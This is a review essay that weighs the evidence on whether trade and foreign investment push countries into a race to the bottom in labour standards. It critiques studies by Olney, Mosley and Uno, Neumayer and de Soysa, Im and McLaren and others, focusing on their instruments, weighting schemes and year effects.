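In 1993 the American company Hoover moved a vacuum cleaner plant from Dijon in France to Cambuslang in Scotland. Britain was then advertising its flexible hiring and firing rules to foreign investors, and a Hoover executive named France's higher non-wage labour costs as one reason for moving. The French government called the move "social dumping" and asked the European Commission to investigate.

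Olney tested whether such cases reflect a general pattern, using data from 1985 to 2007 on 26 OECD countries that together held 78 per cent of American foreign investment in 2000. Olney measured labour standards by the OECD's index of employment protection, and investment by the yearly sales of American-owned affiliates in each country. The analysis included country and year effects and controlled for the size of the economy, wages, schooling, corporate tax, trade costs and membership of the European Union and NAFTA, among other things.

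American data are useful because they record where affiliates sell their output. An affiliate that sells to French customers needs to be in France, or at least nearby. One that sells to neighbouring countries has more choice, and one that ships goods back to the United States could be almost anywhere. If firms care about dismissal rules, sales back to the United States should therefore respond most to those rules.

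The table gives the percentage rise in sales that Olney estimates when a country loosens its employment protection by 1 per cent.

| Where the affiliates sell | Basic estimate | With instruments | Long-run estimate, allowing for slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the host country | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| In other foreign countries | 0.22 | 1.22 | 0.54 |
| Back in the United States | 0.80 | 2.38 | 1.32 |
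| All sales | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

This ordering supports the view that the rules themselves affect investment. Governments that loosen dismissal rules often make other changes that businesses welcome, and a growing economy attracts investment whatever its labour law. But these influences should raise sales of every kind, and growth in the host economy should raise local sales in particular. In Olney's basic estimates, the size of the host economy matters most for local sales, while employment protection matters most for sales to the United States.

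The evidence for part of the ordering is weaker than it looks in the table. In the basic estimates, only sales to the United States stand out, and the figures for local sales and sales to other foreign countries are too close to tell apart statistically. A government that loosens its dismissal rules might also adopt policies at the same time that help exporters in particular, which would produce a similar pattern. Olney's controls for trade costs and trade agreements reduce this risk but probably do not remove it.

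An analysis by industry gives some further support. Loosening employment protection by 1 per cent was associated with 0.75 per cent more sales in the most labour-intensive industries, such as machinery and professional services, and 0.5 per cent more in the middle group. In the least labour-intensive industries, such as chemicals and food, the estimate was 0.23 per cent and not statistically significant, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as in the most labour-intensive group.

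Olney uses the ideology and strength of the governing party, and the share of workers in unions, as instruments for employment protection. A powerful left-wing government is more likely to tighten employment protection, and governments also seem to tighten it when union membership falls. These instruments work only if politics and union membership affect American firms solely through employment protection. This is doubtful, because a left-wing government may also change taxes or public spending, and weaker unions may attract some investors directly.

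The two instruments fail a check of whether they give consistent estimates for sales to the United States. A disagreement as large as the one in the data would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, so the largest figure in the table, 2.38, is also the least reliable. The same check is of little use for the long-run estimates, which rely on so many instruments that it would rarely detect a disagreement. The basic estimate of 0.80 does not depend on any of these instruments and is probably safer to use.

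The effects are also modest. Average employment protection in the OECD fell from 2.45 to 2.04 between 1985 and 2007, a drop of about 17 per cent. On Olney's basic estimates, this would have raised total affiliate sales by about 4 per cent and sales back to the United States by about 16 per cent. Over the same period, the stock of American investment in OECD countries more than tripled relative to American GDP. Looser dismissal rules can explain only a small part of that increase.

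Olney cites four earlier studies that also found more foreign investment where hiring and dismissal rules were looser, including a 2005 study of European firms by Beata Javorcik and Mariana Spatareanu. These studies typically used more subjective measures of how hard it is to hire and fire, whereas the OECD index is based on the rules themselves. The agreement between the two kinds of measure is somewhat reassuring.

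### Whether governments matched their rivals' rules

Olney also tested whether governments loosen employment protection when other countries do. He related each country's protection to the average among its rivals, calculated in three ways: with equal weights, with more weight on nearby countries, and with more weight on countries where American affiliates produce mainly for export. When rivals' average protection fell by 1 per cent, a country's own protection fell by 1.8 per cent with equal weights and by 1.1 per cent with either of the other weightings.

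Taken literally, these figures are hard to believe. If every country cut its protection by 1 per cent, and then responded each year to the others' last cut with one 1.8 times as large, the fall would reach about 19 per cent within five years. Average protection fell by roughly that much over the whole period from 1985 to 2007. Part of the estimate probably reflects something else that moved many countries in the same direction, such as a shift in economic opinion towards flexible labour markets.

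Olney recognises this danger and again uses instruments, here based on politics and union membership in the rival countries. The estimates rise to between 1.6 and 2.9, which worsens the problem of their size. They shrink to between 0.5 and 1.1 with controls for each five-year period, and turn negative with year effects. Olney attributes the negative estimates to the way the rivals' average is constructed.

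The weights also do little to identify governments' motive. If governments were competing for mobile investment, one might expect them to react most to countries that host a lot of it. But the version that gives these countries more weight produces the smallest response in the basic estimates and the largest in the instrumental-variable estimates.

Germany and Spain loosened their rules over the period, while France and New Zealand tightened theirs. Spain made dismissals easier in 1994 and 1997, then restricted fixed-term contracts in 2001. France, which had lost the Hoover plant, raised severance pay, also in 2001. The average decline is consistent with competition between governments, but these histories suggest that domestic politics often mattered more.

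### How the findings fit together

The studies of collective rights generally find that investors do not avoid countries that respect them, while Olney finds that investors do avoid strict dismissal rules. Both can be true, because dismissal rules raise a firm's costs directly and union rights may not. The OECD's 2000 study similarly argues that core standards and other labour standards should have different and often opposite economic effects. Rodrik's results fit this fairly well. The legal working week, which imposes costs on firms, was the only standard with a clear link to textile exports across the whole sample. Paid leave also imposes costs but showed no such link.

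Olney suggests that employment protection may be a useful proxy for labour standards in general, assuming that different standards tend to move together. But Olney also finds that, within these countries, a 1 per cent fall in union membership was associated with about 0.4 per cent stricter employment protection, which casts doubt on that assumption. Union membership is not the same as union rights, but the result suggests that some governments strengthen dismissal law as unions weaken. A finding about dismissal rules is therefore weak evidence of how investors react to unions.

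Olney's sample includes Mexico and Turkey but consists mostly of rich economies, while worries about a race to the bottom are mainly about poorer ones. Olney expects the effect to be larger in poor countries, because less of the foreign investment there is meant to serve local customers. That seems reasonable, but weak enforcement could make the effect smaller, since an unenforced dismissal rule costs a firm nothing.

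Finally, a study of total investment can easily miss a response by the most mobile investment, such as factories that produce for export. Suppose sales back to the United States make up 5 per cent of all sales by the affiliates of US firms in a country. If looser labour rules raise those sales by 16 per cent and leave the rest unchanged, total sales rise by only 0.8 per cent, which few cross-country studies could detect. But for a government that depends on export factories, this mobile investment may be most of what it hopes to attract.

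These explanations are hard to separate because the studies differ in several ways at once. Statistical method alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since the panel of 82 developing countries also shows more investment where labour rights are stronger. The difference between kinds of standard seems the most convincing explanation, because it fits both that result and Olney's. A direct test would compare the effects of collective rights and dismissal rules on export-oriented investment in developing countries within a single study.

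### What governments believe about investors

Governments may weaken standards even if investors would have come anyway. The clearest evidence comes from export processing zones. In its 1996 study, the OECD identified five countries whose laws gave workers fewer rights inside the zones than elsewhere. Bangladesh prohibited industry unions in its zones and presented the ban to foreign investors as an attraction. Pakistan banned unions in its zones, Jamaica and Sri Lanka kept union officials out, and Turkey banned strikes for a zone's first ten years.

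Five is a small share of the 73 countries that had such zones at the time, but the count covers only differences in law and leaves out zones where governments failed to enforce the law. The OECD could not tell whether the restrictions attracted any investment. It thought that investors might prefer a stable workforce to one with few rights and many grievances.

TUAC's *Labour Standards in the Global Trade and Investment System* (1996), a report by the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, quotes a United Nations document that attributes governments' restrictions on unions in these zones to "the belief that unions will discourage foreign direct investment". According to the document, multinational firms had in some cases made restrictions a condition of investing. Brown reports that the four Asian governments Kuruvilla studied similarly thought foreign investors needed predictable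 labour conditions, but Kuruvilla's research does not show whether restricting labour rights was necessary to attract them.

Employers can encourage such beliefs. According to TUAC, when Malaysia's government announced that it would let workers form unions of their own choice, one multinational said it would consider moving to Thailand and another threatened to move to China. TUAC has an interest in the question, and a threat to leave is not evidence that a firm would go. But a minister cannot easily tell whether such a threat is a bluff, and research on the average investor is little help in judging whether a particular factory would move.

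## Studies of openness and labour rights across countries

Research on investors can show what firms want, but not whether workers lose protection as a result. A more direct test is whether countries that opened up more to trade and foreign investment ended up with weaker labour standards than others. Most such studies relate a country's standards to its own FDI and trade, with trade usually measured as exports plus imports as a share of GDP.

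The relationship between openness and labour standards depends on the kind of openness and the kind of standard. Countries with more foreign investment generally have collective rights at least as good as those elsewhere, but new investment tends to go with slightly weaker standards where these raise labour costs. Studies of trade reach conflicting results. Most estimated effects are small, and few studies can show that openness caused them.

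### Two opposite findings on trade

Mosley and Uno (2007), in *Racing to the bottom or climbing to the top?*, studied 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, using the yearly index of collective rights they had built. Countries with larger inflows of foreign investment had better collective rights, while countries that traded more had worse ones. Domestic institutions and the labour rights of neighbouring countries also mattered.

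In *Labor Rights and Multinational Production* (2011), Mosley attributes this pattern to factory ownership, arguing that collective rights improve where multinationals own their foreign factories and deteriorate where they buy from subcontractors. When a brand orders shirts from an independent factory in Bangladesh, the order appears in the trade figures but not in the investment figures, because the brand invests nothing there. Mosley therefore uses trade openness as a stand-in for subcontracting.

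Trade is a rough proxy for subcontracting, because a country's trade figures also include its oil exports, its wheat imports and everything its own firms sell abroad under their own names. The link between trade and worse collective rights may therefore be real but have little to do with subcontractors.

In *Globalization and the Right to Free Association and Collective Bargaining* (2005; journal version 2006), Neumayer and de Soysa reached the opposite conclusion about trade. They used Kucera's original index, which gives each of 160 countries a single score for its record on collective rights in the mid-1990s, from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). They related these scores to each country's trade and accumulated stock of foreign investment in the early 1990s. Countries that traded more had fewer violations, even among developing countries alone. The stock of foreign investment made no significant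 difference.

The estimated effect of trade was fairly large. Where trade openness was one standard deviation higher, the violations score was 0.78 to 1.28 points lower in the whole sample and 0.84 to 1.63 points lower among developing countries. For comparison, the average score for East Asia and the Pacific was 1.22 points worse than that for sub-Saharan Africa.

Neumayer and de Soysa also tested the complaint that globalisation harms workers by spreading free-market policies. They added an index of economic freedom from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, and found fewer violations in countries with freer markets. However, the index also includes the security of property rights, so it may partly measure the rule of law, which protects trade unionists as well as investors.

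### Why the two studies disagree

| | Mosley and Uno | Neumayer and de Soysa |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 90 developing countries | Rich and poor countries, then developing countries alone |
| Period | Yearly, 1986–2002 | One score per country, mid-1990s |
| More trade | Worse collective rights | Better collective rights |
| Larger FDI inflows | Better collective rights | Not tested |
| Larger FDI stock | No effect in the main analysis of a 2005 draft | No effect |
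| Population | A control | An instrument |

The studies disagree about foreign investment mostly because they measure it differently. Mosley and Uno's positive result is for inflows, the new investment that arrives each year. Neumayer and de Soysa found no effect of the accumulated stock of investment, and they report that an early draft of Mosley and Uno's study also found none in its main analysis. In that draft, a larger stock was associated with worse rights only when Mosley and Uno added the share of workers in industry to the analysis, which removed a large part of their sample.

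The studies do disagree about trade, and this disagreement is harder to explain. The inclusion of rich countries does not explain it, since Neumayer and de Soysa got much the same result without them. Differences between the indices are also unlikely to explain it, because both indices follow Kucera's template and draw on similar reports.

Neumayer and de Soysa blamed the methods in Mosley and Uno's draft for the link it found between trade and labour rights violations. The draft did not include year effects, and because trade and recorded violations were both rising over time, they could have looked connected when they were not. But investment was also growing quickly, and Mosley and Uno found that higher inflows went with better rights, so a shared trend is at best part of the explanation.

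They also pointed out that Mosley and Uno had not used country effects, and Im and McLaren make the same criticism of the published version. Although Mosley and Uno had 17 years of data, their results therefore depend heavily on differences between countries, as Neumayer and de Soysa's do.

Population is a more promising explanation. Small countries trade more relative to their GDP than large ones, because a large country can produce more of what it needs at home. Mosley and Uno, among others, found that labour rights were worse in countries with larger populations. If that is true for reasons unrelated to trade, a study that ignores population will find better rights in countries that trade more, because those countries are smaller.

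Neumayer and de Soysa use population as an instrument for trade rather than as a control, together with land area, distance from major markets, religion and several other characteristics. This assumes that a country's size affects collective rights only through trade, investment and income, which seems doubtful. The instruments generally pass a statistical check of whether they give consistent results, which lends the assumption some support. But land area may also affect rights in other ways, so it and population could give consistent results that are both wrong. A simple test would be to add population as a control and see whether trade still appears beneficial.

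Differences in reporting may also affect the results. Neumayer and de Soysa find more recorded violations in countries with larger manufacturing sectors, and suggest that abuses are easier to detect in a factory than on a farm or in a street market. Researchers who do not control for the size of the manufacturing sector may therefore attribute violations to trade when they occur everywhere but are detected mainly in industrial economies. Neumayer and de Soysa also argue that open economies attract more scrutiny. If so, the true record of these economies would be better than their scores.

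In its 1996 study, the OECD compared the timing of trade reforms and changes in union rights in individual countries. In some countries, trade liberalisation came before an improvement in union rights, and in most the two happened together. The study found no case in which union rights worsened after a trade reform. This is useful evidence against a simple race to the bottom, but many governments that opened their economies in those years were also becoming more democratic, and democracy, rather than trade, may have helped the unions. The OECD's measure of union rights also had only four levels, so it could easily have missed a moderate decline.

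Neumayer and de Soysa say that their design cannot give a definite answer, and the same seems true of Mosley and Uno's design. Together, the two studies are weak evidence that trade either strengthens or weakens collective rights.

### Manufacturing, services and takeovers

A single estimate for foreign investment may combine several effects. *Corporate Globalization and Worker Representation*, a review published in January 2024, treats some of them as distinct channels. Countries compete for investment, partly through their systems of industrial relations. Once multinationals have arrived, they may adapt to local unions or avoid them, and their presence also changes unions' bargaining power. Only the first of these channels involves governments competing with each other.

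Blanton and Blanton separated foreign investment in manufacturing, services, and primary industries such as mining. They also allowed for the possibility that labour rights affect investment as well as the reverse. According to Messerschmidt and Janz (2020), in *Unravelling the 'race to the bottom' argument*, they found that manufacturing investment was associated with better collective rights and services investment with worse ones. Blanton and Blanton used country effects, so these results concern changes within countries, although the data covered only about eight years for the average country. The negative association for services also held when they added year effects.

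This pattern does not fit the usual account of a race to the bottom. Export factories can move more easily than telephone companies or banks, so if governments weakened unions to attract mobile firms, the damage should appear in manufacturing.

Privatisation may explain part of the result for services. In a case like Thailand's petroleum services, a foreign buyer's purchase would appear in the data as investment in services. A government that sells a public company may want a weaker union so that it can get a higher price or avoid a strike. Foreign investment could harm workers in this way without any competition with other countries.

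Messerschmidt and Janz also cite a 2019 study by Glen Biglaiser and Hoon Lee, which separated investment by how firms enter a country. Joint ventures and newly built plants were associated with better labour rights, while mergers and acquisitions made no significant difference. Investors in new plants have the widest choice of location, so this result, too, is the opposite of what we would expect from a race to the bottom in collective rights.

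### Collective rights and cost-bearing standards

Neumayer and de Soysa warned that globalisation might improve collective rights without improving pay, hours or other conditions. Messerschmidt and Janz tested this idea using data on 75 developing countries from 1982 to 2010. They expected governments to grant collective rights, which cost firms little at first and improve a country's reputation abroad, but to hold back on rules that raise costs immediately.

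The study sorts the 40 items in the Cambridge index of labour law into five groups. Two groups, worker representation and strikes, cover collective rights. The other three, contracts, working time and dismissal, cover standards that impose costs on employers. The contracts group includes limits on temporary work and equal treatment for part-time and agency workers. Each group has a score from 0 to 1, and the study relates this score to foreign investment in the previous year, controlling for trade, democracy, growth, population, armed conflict, region and year effects.

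The table converts their estimates into the change in a country's score, on a 0-to-100 scale, associated with a doubling of foreign investment relative to GDP.

| Area of law | Doubling of FDI stock | Doubling of FDI inflows |
|---|---|---|
| Collective rights together | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Worker representation | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Strikes | −0.1 (not significant) | +0.1 (weakly significant) |
| Cost-bearing standards together | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.3 |
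| Contracts | +0.1 (not significant) | −0.3 |
| Working time | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Dismissal | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.2 |

The estimated effects of inflows have the signs Messerschmidt and Janz expected, but they are tiny. Even a tenfold rise in inflows would be associated with a drop of less than 1 point in cost-bearing standards. By comparison, Latin American countries score about 7 points higher on these standards than otherwise similar countries in East Asia and the Pacific. These estimates are from Messerschmidt and Janz's 2020 working paper. They published the study in *World Development* in 2023.

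The estimates are probably also less certain than they appear. Labour laws change rarely, so 29 years of data on one country contain much less information than 29 independent observations would. Messerschmidt and Janz adjust their margins of error for events that affect many countries in the same year, but this does not account for laws that stay the same for decades. They do report that the results change little when they average the data over three years or add country effects.

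A larger problem is that investors may choose countries for their existing labour laws. Olney's research on rich countries suggests that American firms expand where dismissal rules are looser, and in the panel of 82 developing countries, investment is higher where collective rights are stronger. Such choices would produce the pattern in the table even if no government changed a law in response to investors. Measuring investment a year earlier does not solve this, because last year's law was usually the same as this year's. Messerschmidt and Janz do not use an instrument for investment.

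Messerschmidt and Janz show that both kinds of legal protection improved in many regions over the whole period, so the results do not imply that cost-bearing standards fell. Countries with large inflows may instead have raised these standards more slowly than others, which would look more like regulatory chill than a race to the bottom.

The improvement in collective rights also contrasts with the decline in the Kucera-Mosley index, perhaps partly because the Cambridge index covers only law. But the two indices would probably differ even on the law, since the correlation between Messerschmidt and Janz's overall measure and the legal half of the Kucera-Mosley index is only 0.25. The overall measure includes cost-bearing standards, which would lower the correlation somewhat.

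Latin America provides some evidence that governments treat collective rights and working conditions differently. Messerschmidt and Janz describe research by Maria Victoria Murillo on the region's labour reforms in the 1980s and 1990s. Governments that deregulated mostly loosened rules on working conditions and seldom changed collective rights. Colombia and Guatemala in the early 1990s, and Panama later in the decade, strengthened collective rights while weakening the protection of working conditions. Murillo thought this pattern was consistent with economic pressure, because rules on working conditions affect labour costs more directly.

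These cases seem more persuasive than the regressions, because they show governments strengthening one kind of law while weakening the other. They also qualify the assumption in Mosley's book that stronger collective rights generally go with better wages and conditions. But economic pressure need not come from competition with other countries. A government in a debt crisis might loosen its dismissal rules to encourage domestic firms to hire, whatever its neighbours were doing.

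The estimates for trade fit the theory less well. Countries with twice as much trade relative to GDP scored roughly 5 points lower on contracts but roughly 5 points higher on working time, and about the same on dismissal. These differences are many times larger than those for investment. If governments weakened expensive rules to compete for exports, scores on working time should have been lower too. Messerschmidt and Janz were mainly interested in investment and did not try to explain this pattern, which may reflect differences between countries that have little to do with trade.

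### Changes within countries

Im and McLaren's model predicts that cheaper cross-border production has no effect on bargaining rights. They looked for an effect in data from 1985 to 2002, using the Kucera-Mosley index, arranged so that higher scores mean better rights, and the stock of foreign investment relative to GDP. Between 1990 and 2000, foreign investment rose and collective rights weakened in most countries, but rights did not weaken most in the countries where investment grew most.

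Their regressions include country and year effects and allow rich, poor and formerly communist countries to follow different paths over time. In the simplest version, a rise in investment worth 10 per cent of GDP went with a fall of about 0.01 points in the index, which is effectively zero given that countries range from 2.5 to 37.

There are two reasons to doubt this estimate. First, politics can affect both investment and labour rights. Im and McLaren give the example of a pro-business party that wins power, cuts corporate tax and restricts unions. Investment would rise and labour rights would fall, but investment would not have caused the fall. Second, a few economies with very high foreign investment, presumably financial centres, could dominate the result. Foreign investment in the data averages 38 per cent of GDP, but the maximum is 2,391 per cent.

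To deal with the first problem, Im and McLaren built an instrument from the behaviour of investing countries. Suppose that three-quarters of the foreign investment in Honduras originally came from the United States and a quarter from Spain. If American firms later invest much more in the rest of the world, they will probably invest more in Honduras too, for reasons unrelated to Honduran politics. The instrument is

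0.75 × American investment outside Honduras + 0.25 × Spanish investment outside Honduras

which is then divided by Honduras's initial GDP. If American investment outside Honduras grows from $1,000 billion to $1,400 billion while Spanish investment stays at $200 billion, the sum rises from 800 to 1,100.

This works only if the instrument predicts how much investment countries receive. Researchers check this with the first-stage F statistic, which should be above 10 by a common rule of thumb. In Im and McLaren's main instrumented version, it is 0.16, so the instrument barely predicts investment. Taken at face value, the estimate is compatible with a 10-point rise in investment lowering the index by 20 points or raising it by 14, and even that range is unreliable when an instrument is so weak. The lack of a significant effect in this version is therefore not evidence that investment has no effect.

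The instrument performed much better, with an F statistic of 20, when Im and McLaren let the effect of investment depend on how far away a country's competitors were. For each country that invests in Honduras, for example, they calculated the average distance from Honduras to the other places where that country invests, weighted by how much each place receives. They expected investment to harm labour rights more where competitors were close, because a firm can more easily replace a factory with one nearby.

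They found the opposite. Investment was associated with better collective rights in countries whose competitors were nearby and with worse rights in countries whose competitors were far away. They estimate that the effect changes sign at an average distance of just under 10,000 kilometres. For the median country, it is small and not significant.

Im and McLaren estimate the effect of raising a country's foreign investment from the 25th to the 75th percentile. If the country has the closest competitors, its labour rights would improve by about 6 to 7 points, or 50 to 60 per cent of the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the rights index. If it has the most distant competitors, its labour rights would worsen by 10 to 20 per cent of that gap. Im and McLaren describe these effects as relatively small, but 6 points is nearly a full standard deviation of the index.

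One possible explanation is that distance partly measures whether a country is in or near Europe. The data on investors cover only OECD members, and much of their investment goes to other European countries, so European hosts tend to have nearby competitors. Several of these hosts were also preparing to join the European Union during these years, which may have both attracted investors and encouraged better labour laws. Separate time paths for formerly communist countries should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. The same instrument also fails badly in one version and works well in another, which is odd and a reason for caution about the surprising result too.

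Distance is an imperfect measure of competition. Im and McLaren also measure competition by how similar two countries' industries are, which is closer to their theory, but the F statistic then falls to 0.08. This second measure also uses only seven sectors, one of which is all of manufacturing, so a country that makes shirts and a country that makes cars could look identical.

Im and McLaren conclude that there is little evidence of an effect in either direction, and they repeat this in their 2023 version. That is a fair description of the evidence, but it does not show that globalisation leaves collective rights unchanged. Their best-identified result suggests that the effect differs between countries, and the analysis meant to measure the average effect has almost no power to detect one.

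### Labour inspection

Labour inspection is a more direct measure of enforcement than most of these indices. In *Globalization, Domestic Institutions, and Enforcement of Labor Law*, Ronconi (2012) considers both globalisation and domestic institutions as influences on enforcement in Latin America.

A later survey by Ronconi describes several domestic influences on enforcement. Governments that rely on workers' support devote more resources to inspection, although researchers still debate this. Unions encourage enforcement, but in poorer countries they can draw inspectors from small informal firms to the larger ones where their members work. Independent and professional inspectorates enforce more, presumably because their staff gain experience and can take a longer view.

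A simple comparison between trade and inspection is hard to interpret, because opening to trade may bring large formal employers and stronger unions to export industries, and so more inspections, while leaving workers in small firms with fewer inspectors.

Stricter enforcement of labour law can also accompany trade if a trading partner insists on it. Dewan and Ronconi estimate that signing a trade agreement with the United States led Latin American countries to employ 20 per cent more labour inspectors and carry out 60 per cent more inspections, though NAFTA does not seem to have had this effect in Mexico. A study that measured only the amount of trade would not distinguish between countries with and without such an agreement.

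### Child labour

The cross-country evidence on child labour is more consistent. Countries with more trade and foreign investment have less child labour, mainly because they are richer.

Davies and Voy (2007), in *The Effect of FDI on Child Labor*, report the results of a separate study of child labour that Neumayer and de Soysa published in 2005. The share of children at work was 0.03 percentage points lower where the stock of foreign investment was higher by 1 per cent of GDP, and 0.06 points lower where trade was higher by the same amount. By these estimates, a country would need extra foreign investment worth about a third of its GDP to reduce child labour by 1 percentage point.

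Davies and Voy suspected that these figures were biased, because multinationals tend to avoid countries with few skilled workers, which also tend to have more child labour. Using data for 145 countries in 1995, they applied an instrument for foreign investment that draws on geography, and the estimated benefit of investment became much larger. But when they compared countries with similar income per head, neither investment nor trade had a reliable effect. Eric Edmonds and Nina Pavcnik had found the same for trade in 2006.

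The result was similar with data from 1980 and 1990. When Davies and Voy combined the three years and included country effects, the estimates kept the same signs but became much less significant. The child labour data from the earlier years are of doubtful quality, so this test is not very informative.

Trade and investment may still reduce child labour by raising family incomes, which may keep children in school. These studies do not rule this out, because an analysis that holds income constant removes that benefit by design. Davies and Voy accept this explanation and conclude that governments may cancel some of the benefit for children if they attract multinationals with tax breaks and then raise taxes on households to pay for them.

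The studies provide evidence against the common fear that export factories pull children out of school by increasing the demand for cheap labour. If this happens, the effect is too small to appear in national figures once income is taken into account. It could still be important in particular industries or regions.

However, child labour is a poor test of a race to the bottom. Neumayer and de Soysa note that where families depend on their children's earnings, a legal ban may have little effect even if the government is sincere. A country's laws on unions or dismissal are therefore better evidence of how its government responds to competition than the amount of child labour there.

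### Who the competitors are

Some researchers have shifted from studying how much a country trades to studying whom it trades with. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, report that a country's labour rights depend on those of its trading partners rather than on its overall openness. This might explain some of the conflict between the earlier studies, since the same amount of trade could have different effects depending on which countries buy the exports.

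Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso (2026), in *Do Labor Provisions in Trade Agreements Improve Labor Rights?*, examine rights in law and in practice in 105 developing countries from 1995 to 2021, but they study labour provisions in trade agreements rather than the volume of trade. Patrick Wagner and Damian Raess studied firms from developing countries that invest abroad. According to a summary by SciPod, labour rights tended to improve in countries whose firms invested in Europe, but not in those whose firms invested in the United States.

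The race-to-the-bottom claim is about competition between exporting countries, which the ratio of trade to GDP does not measure. Bangladesh sells clothes to Germany but competes with Vietnam and Cambodia, and it may trade little with either. Two countries can also have the same ratio, say 60 per cent, when one exports shirts and the other exports oil, for which labour standards hardly affect the price.

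Im and McLaren tried to measure competition for investment more directly by counting, for each country, the other countries that receive money from the same investors. The count had no significant average effect on collective rights. But the average country had 104 competitors by this measure, most of which were probably not serious alternatives for any given factory.

A country's trade ratio can fall even as the competition it faces grows. Suppose Vietnam loosens its limits on working hours and wins clothing orders that had gone to Bangladesh. Bangladesh's exports fall, so it looks less open than before. If its government responds by loosening its own limits, the data will show its trade and labour standards falling together. A study that relied on the trade ratio would count this as evidence that less trade leads to weaker standards, although Bangladesh loosened its limits in response to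 competition from Vietnam.

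## Studies of whether governments follow rivals' cuts

The most direct test of a race to the bottom is whether a country's labour standards fall when its competitors' standards fall. Davies and Vadlamannati found that they do, mainly in practices rather than laws, and Wang later reached the same conclusion. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi measured competition between exporters more carefully and found no such pattern. It is hard to tell whether the positive results reflect competition or a decline that countries shared for other reasons, so the negative result seems more convincing, although the study behind it tested only part of the claim.

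### The equation

All three studies estimate a version of the same equation:

own standard = slope × rivals' average standard + controls

The slope measures how closely a country follows its rivals. With a slope of 0.5, a one-point fall in the rivals' average goes with a half-point fall at home. A slope of zero means the country does not respond, and a negative slope means it moves in the opposite direction. The controls are other influences on labour standards, such as income, democracy and government ideology.

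*A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati 2013) used data on 135 countries over 17 years and found that a country's labour standards tended to move in the same direction as its rivals'. This pattern was clearer for practices than for laws and strongest among developing countries with weak standards. The detailed figures below come from the 2011 working paper, which covers 148 countries from 1985 to 2002 and reaches much the same conclusions. It uses the Kucera-Mosley index of collective rights and gives more weight to rivals with larger economies, higher incomes per head or more trade relative to GDP.

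| Slope in the 2011 working paper | Weights based on GDP | Weights based on income per head | Weights based on trade openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Practices | 0.37 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Laws | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Davies and Vadlamannati prefer the GDP weights, under which a one-point fall in every other country's combined score lowers a country's own score by 0.41 points. If the rivals' average falls by one standard deviation (2.4 points), the country's score falls by about 1 point, or 3.8 per cent of the average score.

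### Whether the cuts die out

If a world recession led every government to cut its standard by 1 point, each would see its rivals' average fall by 1 point and cut a further 0.41. That would lower the rivals' average again, leading to another cut of 0.17 and then one of 0.07. Each round would be smaller than the last, and standards would stop falling after a total drop of about 1.7 points. Competition would therefore make the drop about 70 per cent larger than the original cut.

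A cut by a single country has a much smaller effect. If a country with a tenth of the weight in each rival's average cuts its standard by 1 point, that average falls by 0.1 points and each rival cuts its own standard by about 0.04 points.

However, the working paper's equation also includes each country's own score from the year before, because labour standards change slowly. A country that scored 1 point lower last year will score about 0.75 points lower this year, other things being equal. Most of a cut therefore carries over into the next year, when rivals respond to it again. If standards everywhere else fall by 1 point and stay there, the country's own score falls by 0.41 points in the first year, 0.72 points by the second and eventually 1.63 points, which is more than its rivals' scores fell.

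If every country behaves like this, the cuts grow over time, because the slope and the carry-over add up to 1.16 and cuts die out only if the sum is below one. The 1.7-point fall after the recession would then grow by about 27 per cent a year and reach 18 points after ten years, compared with an average score of 25.7 in the data. Scores in fact fell far more slowly, by about half a point a year after allowing for the controls.

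Davies and Vadlamannati treat a slope above one as a reason to distrust a set of weights, because standards would never settle. Their preferred estimate also exceeds one once the carry-over is included, although the margins of error are wide enough that the true total could be below one. For practices alone, the estimated total is 0.96, which implies that cuts would die out but take about 12 years to shrink by half.

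### Practices and laws

With the GDP weights, the slope is 0.37 for practices and too small to distinguish from zero for laws. Davies and Vadlamannati conclude that governments compete more by failing to enforce labour laws than by repealing them. This is plausible, because repealing a law is public and may bring criticism from abroad, while ignoring the sacking of a union organiser attracts much less attention. Wang similarly argues that weakening a labour law does a government serious political and reputational damage.

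The results for ILO conventions seem to support this view. In the working paper, countries that ratified the ILO's two core conventions on unions and bargaining scored 0.22 points higher on laws but 0.42 points lower on practices. Each effect grows to about 1 point when the carry-over from year to year is included. The two effects then roughly cancel out, so ratification has no visible effect on the combined index. Davies and Vadlamannati suggest that governments pass laws to "put on a good face" and then overlook violations. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also find worse practices in countries that ratified the convention on freedom of association, but in only one of their two datasets.

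Recorded violations could also rise after ratification because reporting improves, even if workers are treated no worse. Governments that ratify a convention must report on it to the ILO, whose supervisors then examine them more closely. The Kucera-Mosley index draws on those supervisors' reports.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the enforcement finding. It depends on the weights, since the slope is larger for laws than for practices when the weights reflect trade openness. Laws also change less often than practices, so a response in laws is harder to detect. The practices score counts recorded violations, which can include cases where the government arrested trade unionists, so it is not really a measure of enforcement. Counts of inspectors and inspections, such as those Ronconi used for Latin America, would measure enforcement more directly, but none of the three studies uses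 them.

### Why year effects do not solve the problem

Countries' labour rights may fall together only because something affected all of them at once. Researchers usually control for this with year effects, but that does not work here, for an arithmetical reason.

Take three invented countries of equal size, all of which lower their standards between one year and the next.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Average |
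|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, year 1 | 30 | 24 | 18 | 24 |
| Rivals' average, year 1 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 24 |
| Own score, year 2 | 24 | 21 | 15 | 20 |
| Rivals' average, year 2 | 18 | 19.5 | 22.5 | 20 |

Year effects compare each figure with the average for that year. In year 1, A is 6 points above the average and its rivals are 3 points below. In year 2, A is 4 points above and its rivals are 2 points below, while C is 5 points below and its rivals are 2.5 points above. A country's gap is always twice as large as its rivals' gap and in the opposite direction, so the estimated slope is −2.

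The slope would be −2 whether the governments had copied each other's cuts, raised their standards together or ignored each other, so it can't be used to tell how they behaved. A country with a high score will always have rivals with a lower average, because the rivals' average leaves out the country itself.

*Estimation Problems in Models with Spatial Weighting Matrices* (Kelejian, Prucha and Yuzefovich, 2006) proves that if every rival has equal weight and the equation includes year effects, the estimated slope is always −(N − 1), where N is the number of countries. The equation also fits the data perfectly, and every control appears to have no effect. Kelejian and colleagues advise against using such a model.

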